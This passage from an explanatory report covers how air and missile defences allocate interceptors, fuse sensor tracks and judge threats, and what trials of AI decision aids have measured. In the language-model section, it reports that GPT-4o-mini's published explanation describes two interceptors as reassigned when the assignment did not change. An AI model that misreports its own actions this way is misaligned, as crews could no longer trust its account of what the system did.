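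The biggest gap is that no new targets appear after the first interval. In the earlier example of drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles all due at noon, the hard part was deciding what to fire at the drones before knowing whether the cruise missiles were coming. According to Pytlak and colleagues, the version of the problem that includes chance in the planning is still open.

### Rules that need hardly any computing

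A crew may have no optimiser, or may not trust the kill probabilities an optimiser needs. The crew can instead spread each round's shots as evenly as possible over the targets still flying. This rule needs no kill probabilities and almost no computing. As shown earlier, it is the best rule when all targets are equally hard to hit. Chen and colleagues prove that it is also the best when the defence has only two shots a round, however much the targets differ.

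Spreading shots evenly also works well in large attacks if the aim is to destroy all the targets quickly. Suppose the number of shots per round grows at least in proportion to the number of targets, and no target is almost impossible or almost certain to hit. Chen and colleagues prove that even spreading then takes, on average, at most a fixed number of rounds more than the best possible plan, whether there are hundreds of targets or thousands. The theorem doesn't specify that number, and in a short engagement even one extra round could be too many.

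Spreading shots evenly works badly when targets differ a lot and the defence has to stop all of them by a deadline. Suppose a battery with twelve shots and time for one round faces one hard target, with a kill probability of 0.2 per shot, and three easy ones, each with 0.9. An even spread wastes shots on the easy targets. Chen and colleagues describe two greedy rules that do better, both of which assign shots one at a time. One gives the next shot to the target where it most improves the chance of stopping everything, and the other gives it to the target most likely to survive the shots already assigned to it.

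| Rule | Shots at the hard target | Shots at each easy target | Chance of stopping all four | Shots not wasted on a dead target, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 3 | 3 | 49% | 5.8 |
| Greedy, to stop everything | 6 | 2 | 72% | 7.0 |
| Greedy, to avoid waste | 9 | 1 | 63% | 7.3 |

Chen and colleagues compared the rules with exact dynamic programming, which finds the best plan, on attacks of two to seven targets over two rounds. Each greedy rule came within 1% of the best result for the objective it was designed for. Spreading shots evenly was up to 15% worse on average, and the gap widened as the targets became less alike and as the defence had more shots per target.

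Greedy rules can still fail, because they plan only for the current round. With many easy targets and many extremely hard ones, a defence with two rounds should start on the hard ones early. The greedy rule for stopping everything fires too many first-round shots at the easy ones to make sure of stopping them, and Chen and colleagues show that its chance of success can fall to a tiny fraction of the best plan's. The greedy rule for avoiding waste always achieves at least 63% of the best possible number of useful shots.

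All these rules treat interceptors as interchangeable and targets as equally valuable. A battery with several kinds of launcher, defending both a city and an air base, would need something closer to the full optimisation. But when nobody knows how hard a new type of drone is to hit, spreading the shots evenly is a sensible start.

### Learning what an interceptor will be worth later

An interceptor fired now isn't available later, so a good method needs some estimate of its value if kept. The battery in the earlier example has two interceptors left, each with a kill probability of 0.7. It faces a drone that would cause a loss of 2, and the chance that a cruise missile arrives later, which would cause a loss of 10, is now set at 30%. The future loss depends on how many interceptors the battery keeps.

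| Interceptors fired at the drone | Expected loss from the drone | Expected loss from the cruise missile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.27 | 2.27 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 3 | 3.18 |

The battery should fire one interceptor. The future losses are easy to work out in this case, but a large attack has far too many possible situations to calculate them for each.

Reinforcement learning instead trains a model to estimate the future loss from a description of the situation, such as the interceptors left and the targets still flying. The estimates are useless at first. The training program simulates a great many attacks, compares the estimates with what happens next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the two closer. Similar situations share these adjustments, so the model can make a reasonable estimate for one that never came up in training. During an attack,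 the computer adds the estimated future loss to the immediate loss for each option, as in the table, and picks the option with the lowest total.

Pytlak and colleagues describe work from 2000 that already used this idea for missile defence, including choosing how many interceptors to save for later attacks. Problems with up to 60 interceptors and 60 targets took several hours of computing. But training can happen long before an attack, and a trained model usually produces an answer very quickly.

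The more recent *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulates 50 drones attacking three protected zones, defended by four weapons that have to turn, aim, fire and recharge. The drones start about 100 metres from the weapons and fly at up to 30 m/s, so the fastest arrive within seconds. The sensors' position readings are slightly wrong, and their estimates of how much explosive a drone carries are often wrong.

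One part of the model estimates future damage, and another picks a drone for each weapon. When a choice turns out better than the estimate, training makes that choice more likely. Training ran for 80 million time steps. Training became about ten times faster once Palmas stopped the model from choosing drones that had already been destroyed or hit something.

Over 500 simulated attacks, the learned model let through an average of 40.7% of the possible damage, compared with 52.1% for a hand-written rule. That is a large improvement, but the rule was a fairly weak baseline. It scored each drone by its explosive power and its distance from the zones, weighted by the zones' size and value. It ignored how far a weapon had to turn to aim at the drone. Weapons were locked on to a target 67% of the time under the learned model, compared with 53% under the rule, so part of the gain may come from less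 turning. A rule that counted turning time might have closed some of the gap.

The only other baseline chose drones at random, and the comparison included no optimiser. The drones followed fixed paths and never reacted to the defence. Palmas leaves decoys and coordinated attacks to future work.

### Asking a language model

Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to assign interceptors to targets. They wanted to avoid choosing fixed weights for distance, urgency and priority. At each step, a program sends the model a prompt listing the distances, closing speeds, threat levels, priorities of the defended sites and previous assignment. The model returns a row of numbers that matches each interceptor to a target. Ordinary software then checks the row. If it is malformed, the software queries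 the model again, and after repeated errors it passes the problem to a conventional solver.

In the simulation, ten interceptors stopped all ten targets before any reached the three defended sites. Autenrieb and Ostermann say the conventional methods performed similarly in the same scenario, but they give no table of results and leave thorough benchmarking for later.

The test was also easy, because the targets didn't manoeuvre and there was one interceptor for each. If each pairing has a fixed score, this is the personnel assignment problem from the previous section, which the 1955 Hungarian algorithm solves exactly. The language model took one to two seconds per answer. Pytlak and colleagues used the harder formula, which multiplies the chances of missing, and solved a case with ten interceptors and ten targets in 0.004 seconds.

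It is also hard to tell how much the model contributed. The starting assignment came from either the Hungarian algorithm or a random draw, and the prompt included an instruction to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. In a run that started from the Hungarian solution, a model that changed nothing would also have done well. In a sample exchange published by Autenrieb and Ostermann, the new assignment is identical to the old one, yet the explanation beside it describes two interceptors as reassigned. A crew that relied on that explanation would wrongly believe the system had changed the assignment.

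Newer language models are much more capable than GPT-4o-mini and might well give better assignments, but an existing method already finds the best answer to this version of the problem almost instantly. A language model could be more useful for turning a commander's instructions into values and limits for an optimiser, with someone checking them before the attack.

### Does learning beat optimisation?

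On the static problem, a learned model can improve only on an exact optimiser's speed, because the optimiser already finds the plan with the lowest expected loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike* (Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro, 2023) is one of the few studies to compare the two, though it covers an attacker choosing targets rather than a defender allocating interceptors. Its learned model came close to the optimiser's results and ran 1,000 times faster.

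How much that speed-up matters depends on the optimiser used for comparison. Gaudet and colleagues used nonlinear integer programming, which may mean working directly on the multiplying formula. According to Pytlak and colleagues, solving a problem with 200 weapons and 200 targets that way takes tens of minutes or more, while branch-price-and-cut took about a tenth of a second. A method 1,000 times faster than the slow approach may therefore be no faster than branch-price-and-cut.

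A learned model is more likely to beat an optimiser when the attack unfolds over time, because the exact future loss is too hard to calculate and the optimiser has to simplify. Pytlak and colleagues, for example, leave out new arrivals. A model trained on thousands of simulated attacks arriving in waves could learn to hold interceptors back, if the enemy's next attack resembles the simulated ones. However, none of these experiments compares a learned model with a receding-horizon optimiser while new targets keep arriving, so there is no good evidence yet that the learned model does better in that case.

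Ordinary optimisation also struggles with targets that react to the defence. Learning can help with this, and so can game theory. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026) simulated a swarm of drones defending against another swarm. The baseline planned only the defenders' moves. The alternative assumed that the intruders would also choose their best moves, and looked for a pair of plans that neither side could improve by changing its own. Against intruders that could evade, this raised the chance of a successful defence from 94.6% to 96.8%. Cutting failures by about two-fifths is worthwhile, though the baseline already succeeded most of the time.

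Learning and optimisation can also work together. *Fast Assignment in Asset-Guarding Engagements using Function Approximation* (2024) uses one learned model to predict whether an interceptor can reach a target and another to predict how soon. A conventional solver then uses these predictions to choose the pairings that make the slowest interception as quick as possible. Assigning 100 interceptors to 100 targets means checking 10,000 pairs, so fast predictions save a lot of time. This seems the most promising use of learning for now, because the solver still guarantees that the plan obeys the limits people have set, and engineers can test the predictions separately.

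### What the calculations take as given

The exact methods need a kill probability for every interceptor against every target, and in a real war many of these are rough guesses. On the 400-by-400 case, the methods Pytlak and colleagues tested produced plans with expected losses within 0.01% of each other. Errors in the kill probabilities would matter far more than these differences. In the two-launcher example, the swap assumes launcher A has a 0.9 chance of destroying target 2. If the true figure is below 0.3, the swap is worse than the plan it replaced, but any figure above 0.3 leads to the same choice, so a rough estimate is often good enough.

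The calculations also need correct tracks. If two radars report ten drones as twelve tracks, an optimiser will assign interceptors to all twelve, and the plan will look sensible on the screen. Autenrieb and Ostermann assume complete knowledge of where everything is. Palmas adds errors in position and type, but still gives the model exactly one entry for each drone.

Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, account for imperfect sensing when assigning defenders to attackers. Their method ranks attackers by how soon they could reach the protected zone and how uncertain the sensor data on them is. It also limits how often defenders switch targets, because noisy data could otherwise make them switch back and forth. Pandey and Muniraj prove that the defenders will make a first capture within a finite time of detection, but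 this is much weaker than a guarantee that they will stop the whole swarm.

Most of these methods rely on one computer to track the whole attack and send orders to every launcher. Auction methods need less communication. As Autenrieb and Ostermann explain, each interceptor bids for targets and exchanges bids with its neighbours until they settle on an assignment. This can work over patchy links, but it no longer guarantees the best plan. A battery that loses contact altogether can't tell which targets its neighbours have taken. It can follow the last plan it received, which becomes less accurate with every launch, or divide its own shots among the targets it can still see.

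## How does the system judge what each track is?

An assignment program treats its list of tracks as correct. Before it runs, other software and the crew have to work out how many objects are in the sky, what each one is and where it is going. They are usually right, but when hundreds of objects arrive in one night, even a low error rate produces several mistakes.

### Merging the sensor reports

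Ukraine's defenders use several kinds of sensor. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* describes a radar aircraft that can follow targets 300 to 400 km away, ground radars with ranges from about 10 to 100 km, and other sensors. Radar coverage is still far from complete, so a drone may appear on one radar, vanish, and turn up on another a minute later.

Sensor fusion means combining these reports so that each object has one track. The software predicts where each track should be when the next report arrives and draws a zone, called a gate, around that point. A report inside the gate updates the track, and a report outside every gate starts a new track. When two radars report the same object, the software averages their positions, giving more weight to the more accurate radar. If one radar has a typical error of 100 m and the other 200 m, the combined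 position has a typical error of about 89 m.

Averaging only helps with random errors. If a crew sets up a radar with its north one degree off, the radar will place every drone at 40 km about 700 m to one side. The software may then create a second track for each drone. A wider gate would merge the duplicates, but it would also merge two real drones flying 500 m apart. Henrik Sommer of Systematic, which sells fusion software, told Defence Industry Europe that unmerged duplicates give commanders "a cluttered and confused picture".

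Tracks can also swap identities. If a radar sweeps every four seconds, a drone flying at 50 m/s moves 200 m between sweeps. When it passes within 200 m of a light aircraft, the software may attach the drone's next report to the aircraft's track and the aircraft's report to the drone's. Any label the crew had given the drone then follows the aircraft.

Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, recommends giving both tracks the same mixed identity after such a crossing, because one is the enemy and one is civilian but nobody can tell which. If a later clue shows that one track is civilian, the software can deduce that the other is the enemy. This saves time, but if the clue is wrong, the software mislabels both.

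A tracked object can also disappear behind a hill or into clutter. When it reappears, the system starts a new track with no history, and the crew loses what it knew about where the object came from. Farrell describes joining the two tracks by checking whether the first object could have reached the second position in time and whether the evidence about their identities agrees. After a minute's gap, a 50 m/s drone could be anywhere within 3 km of its last known position, and in a large attack several other drones may be in that area.

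### Friend, enemy or neither

The software can use the radar echo as a clue, along with transponder replies, known air corridors and speed. The echo gives some idea of an object's size, and spinning propellers or engine blades can leave a recognisable pattern in it.

One way to combine the clues is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by the strength of each clue. Suppose a track gives no transponder reply and is outside the known corridors. If enemy drones never reply and friendly aircraft fail to reply 5% of the time, the missing reply multiplies the odds by 20. If 90% of enemy drones and 20% of friendly aircraft fly outside the corridors, the track's position multiplies the odds by a further 4.5.

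If a track gives no transponder reply and is off the routes friendly aircraft use, those two clues raise the chance that it is hostile to 47% on a quiet day with one enemy drone for every hundred friendly aircraft. In a barrage with 300 hostile tracks and 20 friendly ones, they raise it to 99.9%. During that barrage, the system would also rate a friendly aircraft 99.9% likely to be hostile if its transponder was broken and it had strayed off its route.

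The multiplication also assumes that the clues are unrelated. A single hit may cause a friendly fighter to lose its transponder, leave its corridor and slow down. Applying Bayes' rule this way would then count the effects of that hit as three separate signs of an enemy.

Learned classifiers of radar or radio signals can fail when conditions change in ways that hardly matter to a person. For example, motion changes a signal's frequency, and this Doppler shift often confuses classifiers. *Doppler Invariant CNN for Signal Classification* (2025) proposes a classifier whose mathematical structure makes its answer provably the same whatever the shift, even though its training data contain no shifted examples. This solves the problem for a change the engineers knew about, but it gives no protection against a new kind of drone.

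In April 2024, US fighter crews defending Israel had to tell drones from cars. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks*, which draws on interviews with US personnel involved, explains that the drones flew low and about as fast as cars on a highway. When crews found a moving object on radar, they checked a map for nearby roads, then looked through an infrared sensor for headlights or the shape of a vehicle. The flat, empty desert made this easier than it would be over Poland or the Baltic states.

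Rules that protect friendly aircraft also have drawbacks. The Institute describes a ground-based drone defence at a US base in Syria that would not work if it detected a friendly transponder nearby. US fighters helping to protect the base therefore had to keep their distance from it.

### From identity to priority

Threat evaluation combines what an object can do with what it seems to be trying to do. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) lists type, speed and weapon as signs of capability, and heading, height and speed as signs of intent.

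A simple score multiplies the chance that the track is hostile, the chance that it will hit a particular site, and the harm it would do there. If the harm at a power station is rated 10, a drone that is 95% likely to be hostile and 60% likely to hit it scores 5.7. If the harm at a hospital is rated 50, a missile that is 99% likely to be hostile and 10% likely to hit it scores just under 5. The drone scores higher, but if it is 12 minutes away and the missile is one minute away, the crew has to decide about the missile first.

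The estimated chance of hitting a site depends on the predicted impact point, which is uncertain at first. For the ballistic missile in the earlier example, with a range of 500 km, a 1% error in the measured speed moves the predicted impact point by about 10 km, enough to shift it from a city to a field. The prediction improves as the radar follows the missile for longer, but the crew then has less time to act on it.

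In *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026), a US official said that interceptor stocks were so low that US forces in the Middle East were letting some Iranian missiles through, but only when they judged that a strike would not endanger American lives. The official also said that some of the missiles can steer. Predictions that assume a missile will stay on its current path are less reliable for these missiles.

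The system also needs a threshold for calling a track hostile, which should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. *Robust Information Selection for Hypothesis Testing with Misclassification Penalties* (2025) gives a naval surveillance example in which mistaking a warship for background noise carries a penalty of 22, and mistaking a fishing vessel for a pirate boat carries 15. If those were the only possible mistakes, the system should call an object a threat whenever the chance that it was one exceeded 41%. If a false alarm might lead the crew to shoot down an airliner, and officials judged that 100 times worse than missing one drone, the threshold would be 99%.

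### What a 1% error rate means in a barrage

If the system misjudges 1% of each group in the barrage with 300 hostile and 20 friendly tracks, on average it misses three threats and marks 0.2 friendly aircraft as hostile. Over 30 such barrages, it would mark six friendly aircraft as hostile. A wrong label may not lead to a shot, because the crew may catch it or the aircraft may be out of range. But defenders do sometimes shoot down friendly aircraft, as happened to US fighters near the cruiser Gettysburg and over Kuwait.

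These averages hold whether or not the errors are independent, but the pattern of mistakes differs greatly. Friendly aircraft often fly in formation, and one faulty data link could mislabel a whole formation at once. The table compares three cases, each with an average of six wrong labels over 30 barrages.

| What fails 1% of the time | Chance of any friendly aircraft marked hostile in one barrage | Average number marked when it happens |
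|---|---|---|
| Each aircraft's label, separately | 18% | 1.1 |
| A link shared by each formation of four | 5% | 4.1 |
| One link shared by all twenty | 1% | 20 |

The single shared link would look the safest for a long time, because there is a 74% chance that it would cause no errors in 30 barrages. But when it failed, it would mark every friendly aircraft as hostile.

Shared errors also limit what extra interceptors can do. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, calls them common-mode failures and separates them from ordinary misses:

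K = P × [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ]

K is the chance of destroying a warhead, and P is the chance that the defence tracks it, recognises it and passes the data on correctly. The kill probability of one shot is k, and n is the number of shots. If P is 0.95 and k is 0.8, K is 76% with one shot, 91% with two and 94% with three, and it cannot exceed 95% however many shots are fired. If the failures affect each warhead separately, unlimited interceptors would have a 36% chance of stopping all of 20 warheads. Raising P to 0.99 would increase that to 82%.

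### Decoys, jamming and mixed attacks

A decoy is an object that looks enough like a real threat to draw attention or fire. Wilkening explains that a defence with little information about the enemy's warheads and decoys may have to set a low threshold for calling something a warhead. Otherwise it could mistake a real warhead for a decoy and not fire at it.

If 20 warheads arrive with 100 decoys, a low threshold might catch 99% of the warheads but also accept half the decoys, giving the defence about 70 objects to shoot at. A higher threshold that catches 90% of the warheads and accepts a tenth of the decoys would cut this to 28, but the defence would not shoot at two of the warheads.

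Better sensors can improve both figures. Weiner and Rocklin, in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, describe the same trade-off in ordinary radar detection, between missing a target and mistaking noise for one. A stronger signal relative to the noise reduces missed targets without adding false alarms. Jamming raises the noise, which worsens the trade-off.

Ukraine faces this problem almost nightly. On the night before 1 November 2026, Russia launched 433 drones, including propeller-driven and jet-powered attack drones and at least one type of pure decoy, according to Air Force figures in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026).

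Even a correct label can go out of date. Citing Ukrainian military intelligence, Rushton (2026) reports in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* that Russia has turned the Gerbera, originally a cheap decoy, into an attack drone with a 25 kg warhead. A classifier trained to treat anything like a Gerbera as harmless would now be dangerous. Rushton also reports that Russia launched more than 4,000 jet-powered drones in October, some capable of 600 km/h, alongside 4,740 propeller-driven ones. Speed used to distinguish drones from missiles fairly well, but jet drones make it less reliable.

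The official quoted by Turse said that Iran had overwhelmed US defences in the Middle East with a mix of drones and advanced ballistic missiles. Both sides appear to face deception. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage that is the clearest evidence yet of US forces using decoys over Iran.

Mixed attacks can also divide the defence between military services. In April 2024 the US Air Force mostly dealt with drones while the Army and Navy intercepted ballistic missiles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found that the services used different terms, measured distance in different units and could not share data.

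### What the Pentagon asked for

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, asked companies for AI to identify space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the unit acknowledged in its call that current software has trouble telling apart objects that are close together, following new threats and keeping its threat models up to date.

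The Unit wants software that combines radar, satellite images, live video and intelligence reports, then issues alerts with confidence scores. People could review the alerts, or the software could send them directly to other machines. The Unit wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. In five seconds, a cruise missile at 250 m/s covers 1.25 km, which is tolerable. A ballistic missile at 2,000 m/s covers 10 km, a quarter of the final stretch in which some interceptors can reach it.

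The call sets a figure for speed, but on accuracy Peck reports only that it demands "significant" improvements over existing systems. Peck does not say whether identifications scored at 90% confidence must be right nine times out of ten, or whether the scores must stay that reliable against a new weapon.

In February, the Unit had already asked for better sensors, on satellites or interceptors, that can help tell real missiles from decoys, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. It hopes to demonstrate low-cost sensors in orbit within two years. New sensors could help more than new software if the existing data don't show any difference between a warhead and a decoy.

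### Why training and testing are hard

A learned classifier needs many correctly labelled examples. Ukraine has had plenty of encounters with common drones. Its forces destroyed more than 8,000 drones and missiles in October 2026 alone, according to UNITED24 Media. *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reports that Ukraine already uses AI to analyse data on Russian missile attacks. Examples of ballistic missiles with modern decoys are much scarcer, and examples of friendly aircraft flying during a barrage are also rare.

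Developers often fill the gaps with simulation. OptTek's *MDA*, a company page about its own prototype, describes models trained on simulated battles to predict the kill probability of each weapon against each target. An optimiser then uses the predictions to recommend assignments. Such a model can reproduce a slow simulation's results very quickly. But if the simulated drones turn more gently than real ones, the model will learn kill probabilities that are too high, and tests in the same simulator won't reveal the mistake.

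Real tests are few because they are expensive. An interceptor with a true kill probability of 0.74 would destroy ten targets out of ten about 5% of the time, so a perfect record over ten tests can't rule that figure out. It takes about 300 independent trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that the system mislabels fewer than 1% of friendly aircraft, and 20 aircraft on one data link don't count as 20 independent trials.

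Tests can also miss a fault that all interceptors share. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* discusses a US interceptor that reportedly failed a test because of its battery. The same problem apparently affected every interceptor of two versions, but had not appeared in earlier, less stressful tests.

The Patriot missiles that the US Army fired at Iraqi missiles in 1991 are an extreme example of overestimated kill probability. Wilkening puts the actual figure at 0.09 to 0.25, or possibly lower. The Iraqi missiles were so badly built that they broke up and swerved, which created accidental decoys and made them harder to hit. In 1999, designers expected newer interceptors to achieve 0.80 to 0.85. A commander who fires two interceptors and assumes a kill probability of 0.8 for each expects a 96% chance of a kill, but the chance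 is only 44% if the actual figure is 0.25.

An enemy can also change weapons on purpose. In one week of November 2026, Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet-powered attack drones and neutralised 91% of its other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). The figures may not be strictly comparable, since "neutralised" can include drones stopped by jamming, and they describe the whole defence rather than a single shot. Still, a planner who relied on results from propeller drones would probably overestimate the defence's success against jets.

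### How a wrong label produces a good-looking plan

In this example, a battery has three interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.7. One target is a drone that would cause a loss of 2. The other is a cruise missile that would cause a loss of 10, but the classifier labels it a decoy with a loss of only 0.1. The optimiser sends all three interceptors to the drone and reports an expected loss of 0.15, when the true expected loss is about 10. With the correct label, the best plan would have an expected loss of 1.5, so the wrong label makes a much worse plan look ten times better.

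The damage is much smaller if the classifier passes on its doubts. The optimiser can then weight the two possible losses by their chances.

| Chance of a cruise missile, according to the classifier | Shots at the doubtful object | Shots at the drone | True expected loss if it is a cruise missile | True expected loss if it is a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3 | 10.05 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 1 | 2 | 3.18 | 0.21 |
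| 20% | 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.61 |

Even a 5% chance that an apparent decoy is a cruise missile is enough to send one interceptor to it, and little is lost if it really is a decoy. This works only if the classifier's probabilities are realistic. A classifier that reports a 0% chance when the true chance is 20% leads to the plan in the first row.

### Allowing for mistakes

Several sensors can reduce errors, but the result depends on how the system combines their readings. In the barrage with 300 hostile and 20 friendly tracks, suppose each sensor is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent.

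| Rule for marking a track hostile | Threats missed per barrage | Friendly aircraft marked hostile over 30 barrages |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor decides | 3 | 6 |
| Either of two sensors is enough | 0.03 | 12 |
| Two sensors must agree | 6 | 0.06 |
| At least two of three must agree | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The two-out-of-three rule is far better than one sensor on both counts. But if a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects all three, it makes about four times as many mistakes as the table shows. Three radars of the same model may all fail in the same way, while a radar and an infrared camera probably won't. NATO's standard for combining identification data, *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), had a separate section on dependencies between sources.

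The software should also be able to report that an object matches nothing on its list. Farrell illustrates this with two doctors. One gives a patient a 99% chance of migraine and a 1% chance of stroke, and the other gives a 99% chance of allergies and a 1% chance of stroke. Standard methods combine these opinions into a 100% chance of stroke, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors allow. Farrell's preferred method gives stroke 0.01% and leaves 99.99% for something neither doctor considered. In air defence, that could be a new type of drone, and a crew that sees "unknown" has a reason to look again. Farrell's method can also report a broader category when the evidence doesn't support a specific type.

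Assignment methods can also allow for uncertain kill probabilities, for example by spreading shots evenly, as Chen and colleagues suggest, or by mixing interceptor types. Suppose a new type has a kill probability of 0.8, but there is a 10% chance that a hidden fault makes every interceptor of that type useless against a particular missile, while an older type has a reliable kill probability of 0.7.

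Averaged over that risk, the new type's kill probability is 0.72, still slightly better than the old one's. The standard formula, which assumes that misses are independent, therefore gives two new interceptors a higher chance of a kill (92.2%) than one of each type (91.6%). But if the fault exists, both new interceptors fail, so the true chance with two of them is only 86.4%, while one of each still gives 91.6%. Against a familiar drone, where thousands of engagements have ruled out such a fault, two new interceptors would be the better choice.

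## What can people not do unaided, and what have trials of AI help measured?

In US Air Force trials in 2025, software produced battle plans in seconds or about a minute, while military staff took 16 to 19 minutes. But the trials mostly covered general battle planning rather than interceptor allocation, and the main figures describe the software's output more than what crews achieved with it. Whether such software would help in a barrage depends on which tasks hold crews up without it.

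### Watching a crowded screen

The number of tracks one operator can follow depends on how often the tracks change and what else the operator has to do. If checking a track takes five seconds and each track must be checked every minute, one person can keep up with twelve tracks. At that rate, following the 488 cruise missiles and drones in the night attack on Ukraine would take 41 people doing nothing else.

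People also miss changes on a screen they are watching. *Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier experiment in which people monitoring an airspace display missed about 13% of critical changes, which included new aircraft appearing, even though they had no other task.

In their own experiment, Vallières and colleagues gave 51 students a busier task, playing an officer on a Canadian frigate who rated the threat from each aircraft, scheduled missile shots, and had to notice when a harmless aircraft became threatening. An eye tracker separated the changes students never looked at from those they looked at but failed to notice. A brighter symbol might help with the first kind, but it may do little for an operator whose attention is already full. Trained crews would probably do better than students, but the screen never showed more than ten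 aircraft, and a barrage would put far more objects on it.

Fatigue presumably makes all this worse over a long night, but there is little public evidence about tired air defence crews. The closest experiment, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, had people search sonar scans of the sea floor for objects while software highlighted possible targets. Those scans were still images, whereas a radar screen keeps changing, so the results may not apply to air defence. The Air Force trials don't provide this evidence either, because the runs described publicly lasted only 45 minutes to an hour.

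### One decision at a time

A battle manager who deals with one target at a time can end up with worse options for the next, as in the earlier example with two launchers. The problem is harder when a warship uses decoys. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018) describes how a decoy that draws one missile away may cause another, which was heading for a different decoy, to hit the ship. One decoy may defeat several missiles, or one missile may need several decoys, and some decoys burn out before the attack is over, so the officer has to consider all the decoys together. Experts learn to do this with practice, and the researchers trained software on the experts' choices.

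People also tend to think first of the equipment they know. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, a US battle manager, as saying that he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needs to investigate something. A satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems.

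Coordinating several units takes even longer. Capt. Steven Mohan, another battle manager, told DefenseScoop that a complicated task may need weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft and a data link, and that finding all of these together is "a very slow process". Voice radio adds to the delay because only one person can usefully talk on a channel at a time. If each exchange takes ten seconds, a shared channel can carry ten exchanges in the 100 seconds before a cruise missile arrives. Six batteries form 15 pairs, so there wouldn't be time for every pair to talk even once. Data links replace much of this talking if the units' links are compatible and the enemy isn't jamming them.

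### What people still do better

The evidence for human strengths comes mostly from officers' experience rather than measurements. CNAS argues that crews on radar aircraft are valuable because they can redirect units when the enemy does something unplanned, and can keep a force working towards one goal when communications are disrupted. But CNAS was comparing radar aircraft with satellites, fighters and ground centres, and did not test people against software.

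People can also notice when a recommendation makes no sense. In one of the Air Force trials, software proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, when their sensors may not detect the target. An experienced officer would probably catch that. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that this check works when the software is used for a narrow task, because people then have a fairly good idea of what the answer should be.

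That is a serious limitation for interceptor allocation. In the earlier example with five interceptors, few people would see at a glance that the best plan was to send both of the stronger ones to the same missile. With 400 interceptors, a person might notice that a battery was firing at a friendly aircraft, but could hardly tell a good plan from one that was 10% worse.

People's knowledge of the commander's purpose is a more lasting advantage, although software can use a purpose that someone has written down. People matter most when the purpose changes or nobody has stated it fully. If a commander has just decided to evacuate civilians through an airfield at dawn, the crew knows that the airfield is now worth more, but an optimiser will use the old value until someone changes it.

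### DASH 1: finding possible actions

The US Air Force has tested AI help for battle managers in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force divides command into 52 choices, and each of the 2025 trials covered one of them. Companies and military programmers had about two weeks to build and test software in Las Vegas, working alongside the people who would use it.

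The first trial took place in April 2025 with US and Canadian battle managers, four company teams and one military programming team. For each object or unit in a simulated battle, the software had to work out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable, such as attacking an enemy, rescuing someone or resupplying a friendly force.

The crews went through one scenario with only their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reported that crews with the software decided in about a seventh of the time, on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the trial, said the software's errors were "on par with human error". Henley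 works in public affairs for the Air Force wing that hosts the trials.

These figures mix two comparisons. The sevenfold gain in speed is for people working with software, while the counts of problems and solutions are for the software itself. Three times as many valid solutions may also bring three times as many wrong ones, which somebody has to find. If a fifth of all answers are wrong, a crew that produces ten answers has two wrong ones, while software that produces 30 has six.

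The order of the runs probably also made the software's benefit look larger. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the run without AI came first, so the crews had already practised on a similar problem by the second run. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated its effect from that of practice. Practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster, but it could account for some of the gain.

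### DASH 2: choosing weapons

The second trial, in July 2025, came closest to weapon-target assignment. Six company teams and one military team built software to identify the best available weapon for a given target. The scenario was mainly an attack on enemy forces, but DefenseScoop reports that the available systems included the Army's THAAD missile defence batteries and Navy destroyers. When an order arrived, the software ranked suitable weapons, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose from the list.

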